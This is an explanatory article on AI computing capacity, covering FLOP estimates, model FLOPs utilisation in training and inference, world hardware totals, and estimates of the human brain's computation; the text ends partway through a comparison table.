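# Does computing capacity determine how capable an AI system is?

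## What do computing capacity, utilisation and capability mean?

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres. Almost all the work those chips do is simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. Many forecasters therefore estimate how much arithmetic a machine can do, compare it with an estimate for the human brain, and use the comparison to predict what the machine could achieve. An obvious objection is that real machines use only part of their capacity.

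Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre known in November 2026. Its chips have the combined capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If Colossus 2 ran at 3 per cent of its peak, it would still match about 45,000 H100s running at full capacity. The low percentage would not by itself show that it cannot outperform people, because that also depends on the task, the software and what "outperform" means.

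### Operations, chips and models

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Dividing a job's size in FLOP by the machine's speed in FLOP/s gives the time the job takes. Many writers spell the rate "FLOPS", which is often confused with the plural of FLOP.

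The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training its successor GPT-4. The ratio is about 9,000, or just under four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

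A "chip" here means a processor that carries out many operations at once, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) like the H100 or a custom design like Google's TPU. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is precise enough for much AI work. A cluster is a set of chips that share one job over a fast network. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, so a data centre is not necessarily a single cluster. The computing capacity of a chip, a cluster or a company's whole fleet is the peak FLOP/s it could deliver if nothing slowed it down. Colossus 2 has a capacity of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

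The chips run a model, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters, usually at first by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed. Capability is what the finished model can do, as judged by tests or by real work. It has no natural unit and is not measured in FLOP.

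### How many operations a model needs

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by some intermediate value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter per token. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. Two plus four gives the standard approximation:

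training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore requires about 6 × 10²² FLOP. One H100 would take almost a year to do this at its peak rate, or two years and five months at 40 per cent of peak. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak would do the same computation in about 21 hours.

Inference needs the forward pass alone:

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

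The word "active" is needed because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for any one token, needs about 20 billion FLOP per token and 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a thousand-token answer. An H100 could in theory produce around 100,000 such tokens a second. In practice it produces far fewer, largely because it also has to fetch the parameters from memory.

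Both formulas are rough. They omit the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and becomes substantial for long documents. For models that route their tokens, the training formula, like the inference formula, uses active parameters. Reinforcement learning takes additional computation because the model must generate attempts by running inference before they can be scored and used to adjust it.

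The formulas still allow a rough comparison. If the whole Colossus 2 site could work as one cluster and 8-bit arithmetic were sufficient, it would deliver about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 3 per cent of peak. At that rate, it would take under three days to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training required.

### Three layers of utilisation

Utilisation is the share of capacity that does useful work, averaged over a stated period. Capacity goes to waste at three separate points.

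Some chips have no job because they are awaiting installation, in reserve, or between projects. Chips that have a job are not always running it, because hardware fails, programs crash and restart, and one part of a cluster waits for another. Even while a job runs, the chips do less arithmetic than their specification allows because data arrive too slowly from memory or from other chips. In training, engineers usually measure how fully running chips are used with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the hardware's peak rate. MFU excludes extra operations, such as recalculating a result to avoid storing it.

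The layers multiply. Imagine a fleet of 100,000 chips. If 80 per cent have a job, 80,000 are in play. If their jobs run 90 per cent of the time, that is equivalent to 72,000 in constant use, and if those reach 40 per cent of peak, the fleet does the work of 28,800 perfect chips:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29

A manager of this fleet could truthfully report a utilisation of 80, 90, 40 or 29 per cent, so two published figures are comparable only if they describe the same layer.

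An estimate of how many chips a country has can depend heavily on the utilisation it assumes. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China's AI services need the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s running continuously. Dividing by 55 per cent, the assumed utilisation of the chips that serve users, gives 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The author then divides by 20 per cent, the assumed share of the national fleet in operation at a given moment, to get 2.8 million. The author acknowledges that both percentages are guesses and gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent for the second, which produces totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

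Utilisation also depends on which peak rate it is measured against. A chip's peak rate usually doubles when the numbers have half as many bits. On such a chip, a 16-bit job that runs at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak is running at only 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak, even though the machine is doing the same work.

### More work, faster work, better work

A machine might outperform a human translator by translating more pages in an hour, by finishing a particular page sooner, or by producing a translation that a good judge prefers, however long it takes. Computing capacity affects each of these differently.

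The amount of work an AI system can do per hour is closely tied to computing capacity. More chips can run more copies of the model, and output rises in proportion to useful FLOP/s as long as the work splits into separate jobs. Extra capacity speeds up a single job less, because a language model writes each token based on the ones before it, so a second data centre does not halve the wait for one answer. Running more copies hardly improves quality, since a thousand instances of a mediocre translator still produce mediocre translations. Capacity can raise quality indirectly, through a larger training run or by letting the model work longer on each problem, but experiments are needed to determine by how much.

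Low utilisation mostly reduces the amount of output. If utilisation falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, output per hour falls tenfold, but the trained model translates each page as well as before. Operators accept some idleness because a chip that serves only a few users at once can answer each of them sooner.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, October 2025) that OpenAI had the inference compute for tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. They distinguished the number of workers, which depended on hardware, from the tasks those workers could do, which depended on the models. Models have improved since, so the set of tasks is presumably wider now.

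### Conditions and bounds

A condition is necessary if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result. Having enough compute is necessary to train a given model, but it is not sufficient, because 6 × 10²² operations on badly chosen text will produce a poor model. The amount of compute needed also depends on the method, because a better algorithm may reach the same result with fewer operations.

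A lower bound is a figure that a quantity cannot fall below, and an upper bound is one that it cannot exceed. Peak capacity is an upper bound on the useful arithmetic a machine delivers. What the machine has already done is a lower bound on what it can do. If some number of FLOP/s would be enough to match a human brain with the right software, that number is an upper bound on the minimum requirement, because more efficient software might need less.

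Someone who argues carefully from hardware will therefore choose the direction of every error in advance. They take a low figure for the machine's capacity, a low figure for utilisation and a high figure for the brain (estimates for which span several orders of magnitude), and check whether

capacity × utilisation ≥ brain requirement

still holds. If it does, shortage of compute is not what stands in the machine's way. That is worth knowing, but it is a necessary condition and no more, and the software may not exist.

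If the inequality fails with these conservative figures, very little follows, because they were chosen to make it hard to satisfy. Proving that a machine lacks the compute to match people would require the opposite choices, with high figures for capacity and utilisation and the smallest requirement that any software could have. Nobody knows that smallest requirement. Observing that a data centre runs at 3 per cent of its peak falls far short of such a proof.

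### How much hardware there is

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Capacity can therefore grow at a different rate from the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e.

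Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a university institute, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e. Totals based on chip sales can exceed the amount of hardware in use. Epoch AI counts chips once suppliers have delivered them, but they may take more time to install and bring online.

The world's total AI computing capacity is growing very fast, though more slowly than before. Stanford HAI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, and the peak capacity of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the same quarter of 2026. The capacity of the new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The often-repeated doubling time of nine months refers to this quarterly figure,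 not to the total. Epoch AI finds signs that its growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant.

Single sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and that the record has doubled every seven months. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028 if construction keeps to plan. The order is different when sites are ranked by electrical power, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. They describe the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses.

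Even peak FLOP/s is only a rough guide to what the hardware can do for its users. Epoch AI has built a second index, which estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when a model works through long tasks with a lot of text in memory. It accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity but about 73 per cent of its capacity for such tasks. However, the index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, on one of the newest Blackwell systems, the actual throughput was about half the calculated figure.

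## How much of a machine's capacity does useful work?

Large training runs usually use between a fifth and a half of their chips' peak rate for useful arithmetic. A chip that generates text for one user at a time may use less than 1 per cent, even when it is working properly. Most published figures are for model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which covers only chips that are running a job, so the share for a whole fleet, including idle chips, is lower.

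### Training runs since 2019

People who follow AI hardware sometimes claim that model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak computing capacity used to run the model, less than doubled between 2019 and 2024, from 30 to 55 per cent. If that were right, almost all the growth in useful computing would have come from more and faster chips rather than from better use of each chip.

The comparison is uneven because the 30 per cent comes from a single chip and the 55 per cent from a cluster. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) measured the 30 per cent on one Nvidia V100, which sustained 39 trillion operations a second (39 TFLOP/s) in mostly 16-bit arithmetic. When they ran a larger model across 512 V100s, each chip sustained 76 per cent of that speed, or about 23 per cent of its peak. In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached the 55 per cent at ByteDance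 with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia Ampere chips. The ratio between the two clusters is 2.4, so the evidence given for the claim contradicts it.

The share of capacity that did useful work was 46.2 per cent for Google's PaLM, from 2022, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on software that predicts such figures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 H100 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent when Meta trained the model on long texts.

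Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives a speed of 390 TFLOP/s per chip for Llama 4 Behemoth, using 8-bit numbers, but doesn't state the percentage of peak or the type of chip. If the chips were H100s, this would be 39 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is the figure that supporters of the twofold claim use. It would be only 20 per cent of their 8-bit peak, which is the proper comparison for 8-bit arithmetic.

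Two reports from 2026 also give low figures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21 per cent in steady running, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* reports an average of 21 per cent, with peaks of 31 per cent, for a language model's main training phase on older A100 chips.

| Training run | Chips | Number format | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
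|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 512 V100 | 16-bit | 29 | 23% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 127 | 46% |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,288 Ampere | 16-bit | 176 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 400 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | about 32,000, type unstated | 8-bit | 390 | 20%, if H100s |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 16-bit | 66 | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | about 470 | 21% |

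(Some of the speeds and percentages follow from the others by arithmetic, as does MegaScale's number format.)

The share of peak capacity that does useful work varies by a factor closer to three than two, but the claim is right that it shows no upward trend. Each of Beam's chips did about sixteen times as much useful work per second as the V100s of 2019, at a slightly lower share of its peak.

### Where the rest goes in training

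A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many. Llama 3.1 was trained on 16,384 chips. Eight chips shared each matrix multiplication, sixteen such groups each held some of the model's layers, and 128 copies of this arrangement processed different text. The chips in a group exchange partial results within every layer, and the copies exchange their parameter adjustments at every step. If engineers cannot schedule this communication to run alongside the arithmetic, the chips sit idle until it finishes.

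Adding chips makes this worse if the batch, the text a model processes before each adjustment, stays the same size. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, because very large batches can make the model learn less well. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do, but its traffic with other chips shrinks more slowly. Jiang and colleagues kept the batch the same size and increased the number of chips from 3,072 to 12,288. MFU fell from 59.1 to 55.2 per cent with their software, and from 48.7 to 41.2 per cent with a later version of Megatron-LM. Their software had reached 65.3 per cent on 256 chips with a smaller batch.

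At the largest scale, the improvements raised MFU by 14 percentage points, while growing from 256 chips had lowered it by 10. Years of engineering have not raised MFU, probably in large part because developers used the gains to run larger clusters. Faster chips also make high MFU harder to reach. Nvidia's 16-bit peak rose from 125 TFLOP/s on the V100 to 989 on the H100, and memory and network links would have had to speed up about as much to keep the same share of that capacity in use.

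Utilisation can rise as a cluster grows if the model grows with it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a series of runs in which this happened, because larger matrices give each chip more computation to do between exchanges of data. With a trillion-parameter model, 3,072 A100s achieved 163 TFLOP/s each, around half their peak.

The model's design also affects utilization. Beam has 501 billion parameters, most of them in 256 "experts", and uses only 23 billion for any one token. The inactive parameters do not count towards MFU, but the system has to send every token to the chips that hold its experts, and each expert processes only a small part of the batch.

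Dividing a model by layers causes a loss of its own. The chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first text has passed through all the others, and the chips with the first layers run out of work early. Engineers call these gaps pipeline bubbles. They shorten them by cutting the batch into small pieces, so that different pieces occupy different stages at once, and by giving each chip several separate slices of the model. With p stages, m pieces and v slices per chip, the ratio of waiting time to working time is

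(p − 1) / (v × m)

When a model is split into 16 pipeline stages and each batch into 32 pieces, the chips sit idle for 15/32, or 47 per cent, as long as they spend computing. Giving each chip four smaller slices of the model reduces this to 12 per cent but increases the traffic between chips.

Since the chips have to wait for one another, one slow machine delays the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that some machines took about 10 per cent longer than others on the same computation, and removing them raised MFU by 0.7 points. The causes of delay can be obscure. Reflection AI discovered that a routine for a minor calculation took up so much of each chip that network traffic stalled. A different version of the routine cut the time per step by a tenth.

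Breakdowns also reduce the amount of useful work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. That is only one per chip every 5.8 years, but because the job used 16,384 chips, it was interrupted about every three hours. Meta still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

Reflection AI did less well, with only 77 per cent of its main training phase going into steps that the final model kept. The phase lasted 21.9 days and required 103 recoveries. The lost time includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. A typical restart took about ten minutes to produce its first step, and the chips took about another half hour to get back to 90 per cent of their normal speed. After fixes, the productive share rose to 92 per cent for the last fifth of the run.

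Multiplying 18 per cent by 77 per cent gives 14 per cent of peak over the whole period. The formula for training compute provides a check:

6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 6,144 chips set aside for the run would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days at their peak rate. The run's useful work was about 13 per cent of that, although its reported MFU was 21 per cent.

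### Memory and text generation

In training, a chip can process thousands of tokens together because the whole text already exists. When a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, which changes what limits its speed.

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To reach its peak it must therefore do

989 / 3.35 ≈ 295

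operations for every byte it reads. To write one token for one user, it reads each active parameter once. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and takes part in two operations, so the chip does one operation per byte. Its utilisation is 1/295, or about 0.3 per cent.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the chip has to read 20 billion bytes per token. Its read speed limits one user to 168 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle 49,000.

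Operators reduce this problem by serving many users together. With a batch of 64, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for 64 tokens, one for each user. It does 64 operations per byte, and utilisation rises to 64/295, or about 22 per cent. Each user can still get up to 168 tokens a second, and the total rises to almost 11,000.

These figures are upper limits, because the chip also has to read the data it has stored for each conversation, which users cannot share. Large models also need several chips, which exchange data at every layer. For Llama 2 70B on H100s, *MLSYSIM* estimates that each token takes about twice as long as reading the parameters alone, which would halve the percentages above. Sparse models need even larger batches. If each token uses one expert in eight, a batch of 64 gives each expert about eight tokens, so utilisation is at most 8/295, or under 3 per cent.

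*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that "GPU utilisation", a common monitoring figure, may stay high while MFU drops if memory is the bottleneck. A manager could see a fleet of chips that look busy but are doing less than a hundredth of the arithmetic they are built for.

Some models use very little of a chip's capacity even in training. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43 per cent utilisation for a system that ranks videos for recommendation, trained on six A800 chips, and describes low utilisation as common in models of this kind. They consist largely of lookup tables, so they need a lot of memory but little multiplication.

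### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training with text generation. For Beam, Reflection AI used roughly 10,500 chips for about four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text attempts for each one that adjusted parameters. Around four-fifths of the chips were therefore generating text, which memory tends to limit.

The attempts also vary in length, and some pause while the model runs a program or searches the web. In a simple set-up, the chips that adjust the parameters sit idle until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes. Newer systems let the two groups of chips run independently, so training can continue on the attempts that are already finished. Meta says a system of this kind made training roughly ten times more efficient for Llama 4 Behemoth, but it does not give the utilisation before or after.

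Measured MFU for reinforcement learning is hard to find. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed an MFU of 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training to estimate what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Both ranges are assumptions, and the difference between them suggests how uncertain the figure is.

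Low utilisation during reinforcement learning also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a developer divides its chip time equally between ordinary training at 25 per cent utilisation and reinforcement learning at 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning then accounts for half the cost but only a sixth of the FLOP. Anyone who judges the effort behind a model by its training compute will therefore underestimate the effort spent on reinforcement learning.

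### Chips without work

Companies rarely disclose how long their chips sit idle. The limited evidence comes from related figures, and it suggests that published MFU overstates utilization across the whole fleet.

Published MFU figures mostly describe developers' final training runs, which engineers tune carefully. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's in a later period and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. This work uses chips less efficiently because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle while people decide what to try next.

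In an Nvidia study, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that training MFU on the company's own clusters averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, well below the 35 to 50 per cent they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, and an average over training jobs does not cover chips that have no job.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, appears to have done worse. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported an MFU of around 11 per cent for a company with about 500,000 Nvidia chips. If the figure applies to all of them, they did the work of 55,000 perfect chips. A researcher at a rival firm called the rate appallingly low, but added that most competitors find it difficult to exceed 40 per cent. The article blames the stop-and-start rhythm of research, which would leave chips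 idle rather than slow them down, so the 11 per cent may be a mixture of both.

Chips can also sit idle because there isn't enough demand for them. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day, so an operator with enough chips to answer promptly at the busiest hour will have spare chips at the quietest. Sometimes the surplus lasts longer. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that xAI's first large site, Colossus 1, with over 220,000 chips, may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed, and that Anthropic has since taken it over for inference.

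Operators sometimes keep spare chips to take over after a failure. In each rack of 72 chips, Reflection AI used 64 for its main job and kept the other eight as spares, which it used for less urgent work.

These figures don't give a percentage for idle time, so it is hard to use them to confirm or refute ChinaTalk's guess that 10 to 30 per cent of China's AI chips are running at any given moment.

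### What MFU does not capture

MFU is accurate only if the model's operations are counted correctly. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips with a reported MFU of 54 per cent, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. Counters built into the chips measured 26 per cent. The training software had miscounted the operations of an unusual model design, and the authors expect such mistakes to become more common as the number of designs grows.

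MFU can exceed 100 per cent when the peak rate used to calculate it is for a different number format from the one used in training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports training with 4-bit numbers but divides by the chip's 16-bit peak, to compare formats on one scale.

MFU doesn't count repeated calculations, which can make a noticeable difference. Reflection AI repeated the forward pass during reinforcement learning to save memory, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A chip that runs at 40 per cent of its peak then has an MFU of 30 per cent, because MFU counts only six of the eight operations.

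A more serious limitation is that an operation can count as useful and still contribute little to the answer. When training crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the work done since that copy was saved is lost. In reinforcement learning, a model trained by comparing its attempts at a task learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. Meta removed such tasks while training Llama 4 Behemoth and found that the model improved. Many systems that serve users have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check them all at once. This lets the chip do more arithmetic per byte, but the system discards the wrong guesses.

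MFU also doesn't measure whether the model needed so many operations. Meta says that, for the same training compute, sparse models of the kind it used for Llama 4 are better than dense ones, which use every parameter on every token. But sparse models are harder to run efficiently, so a developer who went back to a dense design could well report a higher MFU and end up with a worse model.

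## How much computing does a human brain do?

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure its speed in FLOP/s directly. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to replicate some aspect of the brain, and the answer depends on which aspect. According to a well-known estimate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half the 8-bit peak of one H100, is more likely than not enough to match people on mental tasks. Estimates for copying the brain's inner workings run from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s and beyond.

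The first figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. His examples include solving a complex programming problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only the results count, so the machine need not be conscious or work like a brain.

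Carlsmith compares estimating the computing needed to match a brain to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, and that number will be enough, but a better design might need fewer. A brain-equivalent budget is likewise an estimate of what would be enough, so several different budgets can all be correct.

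### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith uses four methods and relies most on the one he calls mechanistic, which adds up the computing needed to model the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's spike travels along a branching fibre to thousands of junctions called synapses, and at each one it makes another neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight, which changes as the brain learns.

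The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 per second × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 per second × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron. Carlsmith estimates the firing rate mainly from how much energy each spike uses.

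The lowest figure for an event is one operation. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total, with no multiplication. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, since published estimates for synapses and neurons reach only about seven bits. The high figure of 100 operations allows for models in which a spike's effect rises and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that this takes 40 FLOP. The rest is a margin for anything the simple picture omits.

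The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron many times a second, even when no spike arrives. A very simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s. A more realistic model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 13,000, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons with these models requires roughly 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s respectively, the same range as for synapses.

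Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning fits within this range too. Many models of learning need only a few extra operations per synaptic event, and some changes, such as the growth of new synapses, are rare. He also expects the brain's other signals, including chemicals that spread through the tissue and the activity of cells that aren't neurons, to add little computation. Most of these signals are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

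The weakest part of the estimate may be the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while it waits for a spike. If the computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. A single neuron may also be more complicated than these models assume. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would mean 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. However, a smaller network might do as well. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

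Other evidence suggests the range is too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. In one study, about ten variables accounted for most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer, whose components are far more reliable, might not need that redundancy. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, but he admits the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

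Many earlier estimates also fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, though not all are in FLOP/s. Their agreement is weak evidence because nearly all of them came from multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate, so a flaw in that method would affect nearly all of them.

### The functional and limit methods

The functional method estimates the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses the example of EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories using about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed.

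The next steps are largely guesswork. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that this task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the whole brain. He also assumes that recognising pictures as well as a person would take 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2 uses:

10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Other assumptions give totals from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than classify images.

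The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is easier to study because researchers know what goes in and what comes out. Artificial networks that predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so scaling up by that factor gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. An older estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, scaled up in the same way, gives only 10¹² to 10¹⁵, and this wide gap makes the retina a poor guide.

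The limit method starts from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so a perfectly efficient computer with the same power supply could erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

That computer could perform up to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit. The limit drops to about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erases eight bits, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with ordinary multiplier circuits, which erase many more bits per FLOP.

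This limit is firm for the computer but not for the brain. In theory, a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits, so an ordinary computer might need more FLOP/s than the limit to match it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain doesn't work this way. He agrees that matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the limit, but he doesn't regard the argument as proof.

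### Counting messages instead of operations

The communication method estimates how fast information moves around the brain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that this is easier to estimate than computation, because most of the brain's long-distance messages are carried by spikes, which researchers can count.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* borrows a unit from a test for supercomputers. The test gives a machine a huge random network of points and links and times how quickly it can search the whole of it. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points. In the brain, neurons are the points and synapses are the links, so each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

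(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

AI Impacts describes this estimate as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and their firing. Such a simulation has to pass on all of these messages. It may also need others to simulate what happens inside each neuron, and the estimate doesn't count those. The estimate also assumes that neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as neurons that fire rarely.

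The bound doesn't apply to intelligence, because a program that solved the same problems in a different way might send far fewer messages, just as a calculator multiplies without simulating a person doing arithmetic. Exceeding the bound wouldn't make a machine intelligent either. The fastest supercomputer in the 2014 rankings reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, which is within the range for the brain, while searching a random network.

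AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the TEPS figure into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a fairly constant ratio of about 1.7 to 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. At the same ratio, the brain would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. However, the ratio reflects how engineers built those machines. AI chips do much more low-precision arithmetic for each byte they move, so a conversion based on them would give a higher figure for the brain from the same evidence. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 and judged the brain's to be similar or worse, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

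| Method | What it assumes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | A model of the signals between cells captures what matters | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier does a known share of the brain's work | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
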